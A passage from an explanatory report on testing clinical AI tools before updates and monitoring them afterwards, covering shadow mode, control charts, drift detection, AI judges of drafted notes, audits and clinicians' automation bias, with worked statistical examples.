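Mahadevaiah and colleagues also want the tests that prepare a tool for local use to include difficult and rare cases. They suggest collecting new local cases periodically or continuously so that the hospital can repeat its tests as practice changes. A hospital that does this should also keep some of the original cases so that it can compare results from year to year.

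The same approach works for other tools. The reference set for a sepsis score would be stored records of patients whose outcomes the hospital knows. For a note drafter, it would be practice consultations like those in the vendor's nightly test.

### Running the new version in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the new version processes live scans as they come in, but clinicians see only the old version's results. This tests the new version on cases that a reference set of selected and checked scans may not include, such as patients who move, scans that arrive in two parts, and images from a scanner the hospital bought last month.

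Yousef and colleagues explain that a shadow-mode trial can assess accuracy on incoming cases, speed, technical reliability and compatibility with local data. It can't show how the tool affects clinicians' decisions, their workload or patients' outcomes, because clinicians never see the output. For example, it won't reveal whether radiologists overlook the new version's flags because of how they're displayed.

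Shadow mode is also a slower way to measure sensitivity than the reference set, which can give a clear answer in a day. With 30 days' notice, the example service might spend a week on the earlier steps and three weeks in shadow mode, processing 3,000 scans, including about 60 with bleeds. If the versions differ as they did on the reference set, only the old version would find about eight of those bleeds, and only the new one would find about two others. An exact form of the paired test gives a p-value of about 0.11, which is inconclusive.

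Radiologists need to re-read only the scans on which the two versions disagree, not all 3,000. If the versions disagree on 40 scans a week, that is 120 scans over three weeks. Re-reading these shows which version is right more often when they differ, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of either, since both may be wrong about the same scan. The Royal College of Radiologists agrees that a department looking only for change may not need to establish the truth in every case, provided it uses the same method throughout.

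The radiologists who examine the disagreements should not know which version flagged each scan. They should also not rely on the original report, because the radiologist who wrote it had seen the old version's flags. The report is therefore more likely to mention a faint bleed that only the old version flagged than one that only the new version flagged.

Shadow mode isn't always possible. It requires the vendor to supply both versions at once, which may cost extra for a tool on a remote server, and an urgent security patch leaves no time for it. In both cases the reference set becomes more important, because staff can test the new version on it within hours of getting access.

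### Signing off and keeping a way back

A clinician with authority over the service should decide whether to sign off, after seeing the results next to the limits the service set in advance. In the example, the update fails, so the service keeps the old version and sends the vendor the results. If privacy rules allow, it also sends the 26 scans that only the old version got right. The vendor may find that these scans have something in common, such as a scanner model or a type of small bleed.

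Other updates are harder to judge. A new version might miss slightly more bleeds but fix a fault that stopped the tool from processing one scan in 20. The service could reasonably accept that version and have radiologists read the unflagged scans sooner. The sign-off should record this reasoning, because anyone investigating a later incident will need to know what the service knew at the time.

Once the service accepts an update, the Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests that hospitals consider introducing it gradually, starting with a few users or one department and watching the tool more closely at first. It also recommends checking before the switch that the hospital can go back to the old version. A copy of the old software is of little use if the update has changed the database in a way the old software can't read, or if nobody saved the old settings. For a tool on a remote server,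 the hospital should ask the vendor how long the old version will remain available.

Mahadevaiah and colleagues say that a tool taken out of use for an update should return to clinical work only after performance checks. The vendor should specify the minimum checks, and the hospital may add some from its original acceptance test.

### Professional standards in the United States

American hospitals have no close equivalent of DCB0160, so much of the guidance comes from professional bodies. The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) have published the *ACR SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*. It applies to everyone who deploys or acts on imaging AI, including doctors, technologists, medical physicists, data scientists and administrators.

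According to the ICE Community's summary of the parameter and a related ACR programme, a radiology practice should set up a governance group with clinical, technical and compliance leaders, and keep an inventory of its AI tools with their versions and intended uses. It should test each tool locally before deployment, record the results, and then monitor the tool's performance. Practices that do this can earn the ARCH-AI designation (ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI).

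Unlike the British legal inventory, this one records what each tool is for. But practices choose whether to seek the designation. And the parameter's advice on managing AI covers image-processing software that meets the FDA's definition of a medical device, so it offers little help with tools that predict readmissions or draft notes.

Yousef and colleagues report that the College of American Pathologists recommends matching validation to the tool's purpose and the place where staff will use it. A tool that sorts slides for urgent reading needs a different test from one that offers a second opinion. The example service should therefore measure both whether the tool marks bleeds and whether scans with bleeds reach the front of the queue.

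### Whether every hospital should repeat the work

If 200 hospitals use the same tool and each spends three weeks testing every update, they will use thousands of hours of scarce clinical time, mostly to confirm what the vendor already knows. Many will also do the test badly. The Health Sector Coordinating Council points out that even a duplicate test system takes money and staff time, so it recommends baseline requirements and a minimum set of vendor questions for small and rural organisations, and extensive validation protocols for large ones. This is realistic, but patients at a small hospital face the same risk from a faulty update as patients at a large one.

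A small hospital may also have too few confirmed cases to tell whether an update is worse, even if it does everything correctly. Suppose its reference set has only 20 confirmed bleeds. The old version finds 18 and the new one 16, with three found only by the old version and one only by the new. Sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%, as in the example service, but the p-value is about 0.6.

Ten such hospitals together have 200 bleeds, enough for a clear answer. Without exchanging images, each can run both versions on its own cases and report how many bleeds only the old version found and how many only the new one found. The paired test uses the totals of those two counts.

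Some arrangements for sharing this work already exist. The Royal College of Radiologists keeps a registry that departments can use to find others with the same AI tool, publishes audit templates, and encourages hospitals to share their findings across NHS networks. It advises departments to leave large studies of bias between patient groups to national or multicentre projects. Not all NHS hospitals have the software to search radiology reports for an audit, but the college suggests that regional platforms may help in future. In the US, ARCH-AI sites belong to a learning community, which could organise joint tests.

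Shared testing has the same weakness as the vendor's average if the network publishes only a total. The network should report each site's counts, grouped by scanner model, so that a hospital can look for sites like its own.

It would be sensible for a few well-equipped sites to run the full comparison, including shadow mode, for each major update. Every other hospital would still check its own settings, confirm that complete scans arrive, and run its own small reference set. Twenty bleeds are too few to detect a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of bleeds found, but they are enough to detect a much larger fall. For example, if the new version found only 8 of the 18 bleeds that the old one found, and no others, the p-value would be about 0.002.

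Hospitals outside any network can at least wait until a similar hospital has tried the new version. But if the update fixes a dangerous fault, waiting leaves patients exposed to it for longer, and waiting works only if some hospitals agree to go first. Those hospitals test the update for everyone else, so it would be fair for the vendor or the health service to pay for their time.

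## How automatic monitoring raises an alert and what it misses

An acceptance test checks a version once, before clinicians use it. A monitor is software that keeps checking the tool's behaviour afterwards, every hour, day or week. It can watch for system faults, changes in the inputs or in how often the tool raises flags, and loss of accuracy when results are compared with later diagnoses.

Many vendors seem to plan no monitoring at all. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found post-release surveillance plans for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA.

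Suppose the example head-scan service had installed the faulty update without testing it on the reference set. The update misses four of the 20 bleeds each week instead of two. Whether an alert goes off depends on what the service monitors.

### System faults

A monitor for system faults needs only the logs that most hospital software already keeps of how many scans went to the tool, how many results came back, how long they took and which errors occurred. It does not need data on whether the results were right.

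The usual statistic is a Shewhart control chart, which plots a measure over time and sets limits around its normal average:

- limits = average ± 3 × standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how much the measure normally varies. If the measure follows a bell curve and nothing has changed, 99.73% of points fall within three standard deviations of the average, known as the "three-sigma" limits.

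The example service reads about 143 scans a day. Suppose 1% of them normally get no result, which is an average of 1.4 a day with a standard deviation of 1.2. The upper limit is then 5. If a network fault cuts off one of four equally busy scanners, about 36 scans will have no result by the end of the day, and the alert will go off long before that. A fixed rule, such as an alert after 30 minutes without any results during working hours, is enough to detect a complete failure.

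The faulty update returns every result on time, so this monitor stays silent.

### Inputs

An input monitor compares recent scans or records with those from a reference period. It doesn't need diagnoses, so it can raise an alert before anyone knows how the patients fared.

For a single number, such as a patient's age or an image's average brightness, a common statistic is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

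- D = the largest value of |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|

F₀(x) is the share of reference cases with a value of x or less, and F₁(x) is the same share for recent cases. If 40% of the reference scans and 50% of this week's scans fall below some level of brightness, the gap there is 0.10, and D is the largest such gap at any level. The limit depends on the number of cases in each period, n₀ and n₁:

- limit = 1.36 × √((n₀ + n₁) ÷ (n₀ × n₁))

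With 1,000 scans in each period, the limit is 0.061. Using the figure 1.36 results in false alerts in 5% of comparisons, which means two or three a year for one measure checked weekly. A service that checked 100 measures weekly would get about five false alerts a week.

Whole images need a different approach. A neural network first reduces each image to a list of numbers. The monitor can then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

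- MMD = ‖average of φ(reference images) − average of φ(recent images)‖

φ is a mathematical transformation that lets the averages reflect the whole spread of the data, and the double bars stand for the distance between the two averages. To set the limit, the software pools all the images, splits them at random into two groups perhaps 1,000 times, and calculates the distance between their averages each time. It sends an alert if the real distance is larger than 95% of the random distances.

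*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. When COVID-19 arrived, the patients and their X-rays changed in ways obvious to radiologists, but the average AUC of a model that looked for 14 findings barely moved. A monitor that combined image summaries with the model's outputs detected the change, though late.

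The team also created artificial drift by replacing part of a normal sample with X-rays of men. The monitor never detected the drift with 500 images, but with 4,000 it detected it once men's X-rays had replaced 40% of the sample. The example service would need four weeks to collect 4,000 scans, and a small hospital might need months.

An input alert is also weak evidence of harm. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring, brightening or rotating them, and ran them through two models. A monitor of the models' internal image summaries raised alerts in 97% of tests, and a monitor of their output scores in 52%. When the team then altered the internal summaries in a way that could not affect any output, the summary monitor still raised an alert every time, while the score monitor never did.

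The absence of an alert was no more reliable than an alert. The output monitor missed half of the small shifts that the researchers deliberately made to the output scores. Both models were less accurate than the team had required in advance, but in two better models the harmless changes also affected only the internal summaries.

The faulty update changes the model but not the scans, so no input monitor can detect it, however sensitive.

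### The rate of flags

The tool's own outputs are enough to monitor the rate of flags. The old version flags 67 scans a week on average, with a standard deviation of:

- √(20 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 980 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 7

A three-sigma chart would therefore raise an alert below 46 or above 88 flags a week. The faulty update lowers the average to 65, so the weekly count almost always stays within those limits. Averaging over more weeks would help, but it would take about 110 weeks for a fall of two flags a week to equal three standard deviations of the average. Over those two years, changes in the mix of patients would probably shift the average by more than two flags.

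A more refined chart allows for the mix of patients. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on stored images at two NHS trusts. For each image, they estimated the probability p that the tool would report a given finding in a patient of that age and sex. Their chart then kept a running total of the evidence that the odds had changed by a factor R. In the standard form of this chart, each image adds:

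- log(R ÷ (1 − p + R × p)) if the tool flags it
- log(1 ÷ (1 − p + R × p)) if it does not

The total never falls below zero. The team used R = 2 to look for a doubling of the odds and R = 0.5 to look for a halving. To set the limit, they simulated 5,000 periods in which nothing had changed and chose the value that the total crossed in about 5% of them.

Flag rates stayed stable for most findings. But neither vendor updated its model during the study, so the study could not test whether the charts would catch a bad update. The platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the team had extracted one trust's data, so the results for inputs and flag rates cover only the other trust. Several of the authors work for the company that makes the platform.

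In the head-scan example, the odds of a flag fall by only about 3%, so a chart designed to detect a halving of those odds would be barely more likely to raise an alert after the update than before it.

Flag-rate charts are much better at detecting a large change in false flags. If an update reset the threshold and doubled the service's false flags from 49 to 98 a week, the total would rise to 116 and the alert would go off in the first week. The Scottish mammography upgrade, which roughly tripled the number of women the tool would have recalled, would have been just as easy to detect.

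### Accuracy against later diagnoses

To measure accuracy directly, the monitor needs a diagnosis for each patient. Dolin and colleagues express the question as a choice between two hypotheses:

- acceptable: old performance − current performance ≤ τ
- worse: old performance − current performance > τ

Here τ (tau) is the largest acceptable loss, like the margin in a non-inferiority test. Once the hospital sets τ on clinical grounds, a statistical test has a known rate of false alerts.

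The example service could count missed bleeds on a three-sigma chart. The old version misses an average of two of the 20 bleeds each week, with a standard deviation of 1.34. The upper limit is 6.02, so the alert goes off at seven or more misses in a week. With the old version, the alert would go off by chance about once in eight years.

The faulty update misses an average of four bleeds a week. The probability of missing seven or more in any week is 0.087, so the alert takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.087, or about 11.5 weeks. In that time, the tool misses about 23 more bleeds than the old version would have. This assumes exactly 20 bleeds every week and that the service learns every true diagnosis immediately.

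The chart is slow because it considers each week separately. Four misses in one week are unremarkable, but four a week for two months are not. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the excess over time:

- Sₜ = the larger of 0 and Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k

Here xₜ is this week's number of misses, μ₀ is the normal average, and k is an allowance that stops small random excesses from building up. A common choice for k is half the change the hospital wants to detect, which makes k equal to 1 here. Each week the total rises by the number of misses above three or falls by the number below three, but it never drops below zero. Starting from zero, three weeks with five, four and six misses would give totals of 2, 3 and 6.

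An alert set to go off when the total exceeds 5 detects the faulty update after about six weeks on average and goes off falsely about once in 14 years. It is faster than the three-sigma chart and gives fewer false alerts. The faulty update still causes about 12 extra missed bleeds before the alert goes off.

Dolin and colleagues propose that hospitals monitor AI by testing first whether the patient data have changed, then whether performance has suffered, and then which patients are affected. This order works for drift, but in the example the patients and their scans stay the same, so a hospital that waited for the first test to detect a change would never run the second. After an update, the hospital should test performance whether or not the data have changed.

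The position paper includes no experiment and covers only tools that make predictions, not those that write text. Its case for stating error rates in advance is still strong, because without them a hospital can't tell whether a lack of alerts means the tool is working or the monitor is missing problems.

### What alerts do well

Alerts are good at finding sudden, obvious faults. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) analysed 36 publicly documented AI incidents from many fields. Of the four that involved infrastructure, half were detected within about two hours, and all raised an alert. But 19 of the 36 incidents raised no alert, and people found them through audits, manual checks or complaints. The slowest type took months to find, and none of its five incidents raised an alert. The numbers are small, and public records probably over-represent serious failures, but the difference in speed is too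 large to dismiss.

Input monitors are also useful for detecting gross errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated two months of monitoring at 100 images a day. Its method could detect images from a new source, images of the wrong kind, and X-rays of children sent to a tool meant for adults. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test clearly detected a sudden switch to X-rays from another manufacturer's machines. It reacted less strongly to a switch from departmental images to emergency department images. The tube-position tool's accuracy fell after both changes.

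A hospital could use such an alert to learn about new scanner software that nobody had reported to the team running the AI tool. Staff would know when to investigate, but not whether patients were at risk. Gradual losses in performance are harder to detect. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) contrasts sudden "hard" failures, which a single bad input can cause, with "soft" failures, in which performance declines slowly and people may not notice.

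### Drift in the veterans' risk algorithm

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm, Care Assessment Needs, to estimate each veteran's risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. They used the original formula to recalculate the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020, then checked what had happened to the patients by the following March.

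Over the whole period, the positive predictive value of a high-risk score fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate, the share of veterans without a bad outcome whom the algorithm flagged as high-risk, rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. That rise amounted to an estimated 18,288 more false positives. The team found no significant drift before the pandemic, and most of the change appeared afterwards.

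Several common monitors would not have raised an alert. The algorithm ranks veterans from 0 to 99, and the study counted those at 90 or above as high-risk. This group is always about 10% of veterans, so a flag-rate alert could not have gone off. Overall accuracy was 89.9% at both the start and the end, because true negatives rose as much as true positives fell. The AUC was also stable, so the algorithm still ranked patients about as well as before. An alert on positive predictive value would probably have gone off, since the study included more than five million people each year.

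The algorithm had not changed. Much of the fall in positive predictive value came from a drop in the share of veterans who were hospitalized or died, from 3.8% to 3.0%. People avoiding hospitals during the pandemic may partly explain this drop. Even with the original sensitivity and false positive rate, it would have lowered the positive predictive value to about 15%.

This still matters to anyone who uses the scores to allocate care. Among high-risk veterans who received a palliative care visit, the share who neither went into hospital nor died within the 90 days rose from 61% to 69% in two years. Some of those patients may have needed the visit anyway, but the high-risk label had become a less reliable guide to who was most ill.

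The predicted risks had also become less accurate for the patients with the highest scores. Guan and colleagues describe a similar result in a nine-year study of models that predict acute kidney injury. The models still ranked patients well, but their estimated probabilities became less reliable. A hospital that uses a score as a probability, for example to offer treatment above a 20% risk, should monitor the accuracy of those probabilities separately from the ranking.

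### Late and missing diagnoses

The 11.5-week delay in the head-scan example assumes that each diagnosis is known immediately. Radiologists there read every scan, so they may notice most misses within a day. For the veterans' algorithm, the outcome isn't known for 90 days, so a monitor that waited for complete results could not raise an accuracy alert in the first three months after an update, however bad the update was.

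Other diagnoses never reach the monitor. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses tools that report normal X-rays without a radiologist. If such a tool misses a cancer, there is no second report to contradict it, and the monitor counts the case as correct unless someone later traces the diagnosis back to the X-ray.

The quality of diagnoses can change even when a person reads every scan. In ten sessions over three months, Luis and colleagues asked four readers at each trust whether they accepted the tools' findings. The readers' agreement with the tools stayed stable at one trust but rose at the other. The team thinks the rise may show growing automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily.

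Automation bias could hide the faulty update completely. Suppose the old version missed two bleeds a week and the radiologists noticed both. The new version misses four a week, but the radiologists have come to trust the tool and now notice only half of its misses, so the chart still shows two a week.

Software that extracts diagnoses from written reports is cheaper than asking experts to label cases, and Kore and colleagues used it in their own experiments. They warn that drift can affect this software too. If doctors start describing a disease in new words, the software may record the wrong diagnosis and make the monitor's accuracy figure unreliable without any obvious sign.

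### When treatment prevents the predicted event

If a nurse responds to a flag from a sepsis score and the patient gets antibiotics in time, the patient may never develop sepsis. The record then shows a false positive, although the flag was correct and may have saved a life. Dolin and colleagues list a similar feedback loop, in which extra care prevents a readmission and this leads a model to underestimate the risk.

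Preventive treatment can also hide a real decline in a tool's accuracy. Suppose the old version of a sepsis score flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Staff prevent it in 20, so the record shows 20 cases. A new version also flags 100 patients, but only 25 would develop sepsis without treatment. Staff have grown tired of false flags and respond more slowly, so they prevent it in only five, and the record again shows 20 cases. The positive predictive value appears to be 20% both times, although both the tool and the care have become worse.

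A hospital can detect the slower response by recording which flagged patients received treatment and how quickly. But it cannot observe how treated patients would have fared without treatment, so no chart based on outcomes alone fully solves this problem.

### Small groups of patients

A monitor that tracks only averages can miss a drop in performance in a small group, just as a vendor's test can. Suppose one of the 20 weekly bleeds is in a child, and a different update makes the tool miss half of children's bleeds instead of 10%, with no change for adults. Average total misses would rise only from 2.0 to 2.4 a week, and the three-sigma chart would take almost four years on average to raise an alert.

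A separate chart for children would raise an alert much sooner. In ten weeks there would be about ten bleeds, of which the old version would miss one and the new version five. But the service has to decide in advance to keep that chart, and each extra chart adds false alerts. Some groups, such as children scanned on one machine, may be too small for a useful chart.

Input monitors can also be more sensitive to some patient groups than others. In the experiments by Kore and colleagues, replacing 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alert, but it took 30% with patients aged 65 and over. The researchers could not explain the difference. A hospital whose patients are getting older might therefore get no alert from a monitor that would quickly detect an influx of students.

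Sebin and Karaman Sebin add that monitoring limited to measures such as the AUC can miss delays, changes in workload, and effects on subgroups. For example, a tool may remain accurate while its flags reach the radiologist an hour late.

### Limits loosened to avoid false alerts

A limit that detects every small fault will also go off when nothing is wrong. For the example service's weekly count of missed bleeds, the choice looks like this:

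| Misses in a week that trigger an alert | Average time between false alerts | Average time to detect the faulty update | Extra missed bleeds by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 23 weeks | 2.7 weeks | 5 |
| 6 or more | 1.7 years | 5.1 weeks | 10 |
| 7 or more | 8 years | 11.5 weeks | 23 |
| 8 or more | 46 years | 31 weeks | 62 |

A limit of six seems sensible for a single chart. But a hospital with 20 AI tools and five charts for each has 100 charts, and at that rate it would have to investigate more than one false alert a week. Staff who find nothing wrong month after month will be tempted to raise the limits. Raising this chart's limit from six to eight would add about 50 missed bleeds before the alert, though the change may look reasonable.

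Dolin and colleagues describe a trade-off between false alerts, delay, the number of diagnoses a hospital has to collect, and how finely it divides its patients. They argue that hospitals cannot achieve the best result on all four at once and should state their priorities openly. A better statistic helps, as the CUSUM chart shows, but further improvement requires the hospital to accept more false alerts, collect more diagnoses or tolerate a longer delay.

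A hospital can also loosen a limit by accident. If it recalculates the baseline average after every update, the faulty version's four misses a week become the new baseline, and the alert then requires ten misses in a week. The hospital should keep the old baseline until someone decides the new performance is acceptable.

### Using another AI as the monitor

Since diagnoses are slow and expensive to obtain, some researchers use other AI models to check the tool. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models to look for brain bleeds and compared their answers with an FDA-cleared tool's on 2,919 CT studies. Disagreement with the tool suggested that the radiologist should be more cautious about its result.

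The method needs no diagnoses once the models are trained, and it works on a commercial tool whose inner workings are secret. But the cleared tool was wrong in 592 studies, and in 138 of these (23%) all five models gave the same wrong answer. Most of those 138 scans showed either very faint bleeds or features that looked much like a bleed. Models trained for the same task often have difficulty with the same cases.

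The benefit also depended on how common bleeds were. Where 5% of patients had one, checking the tool's negative results produced false warnings in 1.4% of cases and improved accuracy by only 0.41%. In the example service, only 2% of scans show a bleed, so the trade-off between false warnings and improved accuracy would probably be worse.

For tools that draft notes, the monitor is often an AI judge, a language model like the grader that Innolitics proposed for nightly tests. One vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026), so clinicians could not check them all.

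Abou Mrad and colleagues report a test of eight designs in which AI judges were good at detecting added or altered facts, but little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. Asking a judge to check for completeness did not solve this. Detection partly recovered only when the judge compared every fact in the transcript with the note. A judge could therefore pass a note that left out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returned.

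As with that grader, high overall agreement with clinicians does not show that a judge can find rare errors. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, the judge and clinicians agree on 90 of 100 notes, but the judge passes all five unsafe notes.

The judge is also software that changes. In an audit of three commercial note drafters, rewording the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Updating the model it runs on can also change its judgments. If an update to the note drafter doubles the number of omitted facts, and an update to the judge in the same week makes it half as likely to detect an omission, the reported error rate stays the same and no alert goes off.

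Abou Mrad and colleagues propose regularly testing the judge on its reference set of notes that clinicians have already graded. Because a fixed set can't show how well the judge performs on new kinds of patient, they also suggest a CUSUM chart of how often clinicians disagree with the judge on newly audited notes. The chart depends on clinicians continuing to read notes that the judge has passed. A rise in disagreement could come from the note drafter, the judge or the mix of patients, so someone would have to find out which. Much of the evidence on AI judges is recent and needs confirmation.

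## What human review adds when no alert has fired

An accuracy chart at the example head-scan service counts every missed bleed the same way. After the faulty update, the tool misses four bleeds in a typical week, which is too few to trigger an alert. But a radiologist who opens those four scans might see that three show a thin layer of blood along the inside of the skull. That pattern is a good reason to call the vendor in the first week.

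People can also check things that no chart tracks. The Royal College of Radiologists groups what a department should monitor into people (whether staff use the tool as intended), process (whether it handles all the right images promptly) and product (whether its findings are accurate). Software can track most of the process and some of the accuracy, but somebody has to talk to the night staff to find out whether they have begun to treat unflagged scans as normal.

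### Forms of review

A hospital can combine several kinds of review:

- In a scheduled audit, staff compare the tool's results over a set period with the best available diagnoses.
- In a random sample, clinicians re-read some of the cases that the tool did not flag.
- In a search for disagreements, staff compare the tool's flags with the written reports and examine the cases that differ.
- User feedback, from surveys or an error-reporting button, gathers what clinicians notice in daily work.
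- After an update, staff do some of this more often for a while.

Feedback takes the least effort of these, and the college says that it can give early warning of problems that a formal audit misses. But it is more likely to reveal false flags than missing ones. Radiologists at the example service see 49 false flags a week and may well complain about them. They notice a missing flag only if they find the bleed themselves and then check what the tool did. The faulty update leaves the number of false flags unchanged, so the number of complaints would probably stay the same.

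Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about generative AI in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*. They think complaints and serious incident reports are unlikely to be enough on their own. Most of them work for Google, which has no obvious interest in asking for more monitoring of these models.

### The audit for collapsed lungs

The college's example audit, for a tool that detects collapsed lungs, has two phases. The hospital first runs the tool in shadow mode, and reviewers look for collapsed lungs that the radiologist's report missed but the tool flagged. Once experts have confirmed these cases, the reviewers calculate the enhanced detection rate:

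- enhanced detection rate = extra cases found by the tool ÷ all confirmed cases

Suppose 50 patients had a collapsed lung, the reports missed four of them, and the tool flagged three of those four. The share of cases that only the tool caught is 3 ÷ 50, or 6%. If that rate is near zero, a hospital might reasonably ask why it is buying the tool, unless it mainly wants faster reports.

The reviewers repeat the audit once clinicians can see the results. They also read the notes that emergency doctors wrote before the radiologist's report arrived, to see whether the tool helps them recognise a collapsed lung earlier. Later rounds can show changes in how the tool or the clinicians perform.

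The college gives an example of a result that should prompt action. If the rate of disagreement between the tool and clinicians on collapsed-lung cases rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, the department could review the affected cases and watch all the tool's collapsed-lung results more closely until it understands the cause. These percentages are illustrative, and the college leaves each department to set its own limits, sample sizes and timetable.

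A department that adopted audits would need enough cases in each one to detect a rise in disagreements. With 100 cases per audit, a rise from three disagreements to eight could easily be chance, with a p-value of about 0.2. With 300 cases per audit, the same rise in rate, from nine disagreements to 24, gives a p-value of about 0.01.

The result also depends on which cases the department counts. Assume for now that the radiologists at the example service are always right. The old version's results differ from theirs on 51 of 1,000 scans a week (two missed bleeds and 49 false flags). The faulty version's results differ on 53, so the rate rises from 5.1% to 5.3%, which nobody would notice. But among the 20 scans that show a bleed, the rate doubles from 10% to 20%. An audit of this tool should therefore count missed bleeds and false flags separately.

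### Random samples and searches of reports

For this tool, radiologists would learn almost nothing about missed bleeds from re-reading a random sample of unflagged scans each week. Before the update, the 933 unflagged scans in a typical week include two bleeds, so a sample of 100 contains about 0.2 on average. After the update, the average is about 0.4, and nearly two-thirds of the weekly samples would still contain none. In six months, radiologists would re-read 2,600 scans and find about 11 missed bleeds, compared with five or six with the old version.

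A clean sample is easy to over-interpret. If a tool misses a bleed in a share p of unflagged scans, the chance that n of those scans contain no missed bleed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit for p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The second line follows because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 100 unflagged scans contain no missed bleed, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, the service would miss 28 bleeds a week, which is more than the total number it sees in a week.

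To rule out the faulty version's miss rate of 0.43%, the service would need to check about 700 scans and find no missed bleeds. A good tool would usually fail this test, because even with the old version, nearly four in five samples of that size would contain at least one missed bleed.

Searching the reports is far more efficient. Software picks out the reports that mention a bleed, and staff check which of those scans the tool failed to flag. A radiologist then has only a handful of scans to look at:

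| Method | Scans to re-read each week | Missed bleeds found with the old version | Missed bleeds found with the faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of unflagged scans | 100 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Every unflagged scan | About 935 | 2 | 4 |
| Search of reports, if radiologists notice every bleed the tool misses | 2 to 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Search of reports, if radiologists notice half of them | 1 or 2 | 1 | 2 |

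The rule of three is also more useful when applied to confirmed bleeds. If the tool flags all of the last 30, it probably misses fewer than 10% of bleeds.

Random samples work much better where errors are common, as they are in drafted notes. The vendor's nightly test has ten facts per note and a 2% omission rate. At that rate, about 18 notes in a random sample of 100 will lack at least one fact. If a model change doubles the omission rate to 4%, the number rises to about 34, and one sample is probably enough to show the change. Drafted notes have no equivalent of the radiologist's report to search, so the reviewer has to compare each note with the recording.

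### Mistakes that readers and the tool share

A search of reports finds a missed bleed only if the radiologist noticed it. Suppose radiologists confirm every bleed the tool flags but overlook half of those it misses. With the old version, the tool flags 18 bleeds and the reports mention one more, so the audit gives a sensitivity of 18 ÷ 19, or 94.7%. With the faulty version, the tool flags 16 and the reports mention two more, so the audit gives 16 ÷ 18, or 88.9%.

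True sensitivity has fallen by ten percentage points, from 90% to 80%, but measured sensitivity has fallen by less than six, from a starting point that was also wrong. A manager who knows the vendor promised 90% would see the latest measurement of 88.9% and probably conclude that the tool was working as advertised.

When an AI judges clinical text, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reviewing a random sample of the cases where it agrees with the clinician, because both may have made the same error. The same reasoning applies to scans, but the figures above show how many a random sample would need. The service could instead start with scans more likely to contain a missed bleed. It might re-read the first scan of every patient whose repeat scan within a week showed a bleed, or unflagged scans that scored just below the threshold.

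Abou Mrad and colleagues advise analysing such high-risk samples separately from random ones. Errors are more common in the high-risk samples, so they can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. They can still show whether radiologists are overlooking the same bleeds as the tool.

Even careful reviewers may disagree. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists judged which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The urologists used the same guidelines and transcripts, but their agreement was only slight to fair. A hospital that has one clinician review notes this quarter and another the next could mistake a change of reviewer for a change in the tool. Having both clinicians review some of the same notes would show how much their judgments differ.

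### How far a tool's answer sways clinicians

The assumption that radiologists overlook half of the tool's misses is invented, but automation bias is well documented. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured it. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

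When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but they still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly.

Other experiments suggest that common remedies are weak. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing clinicians an image-based explanation of the AI's answer did not significantly reduce this loss. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

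Automation bias also occurs with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised simulation in breast imaging, found that residents with more training were much less susceptible (odds ratio 0.09). But the size of this training effect is very uncertain, because only 20 residents took part and they read descriptions of cases.

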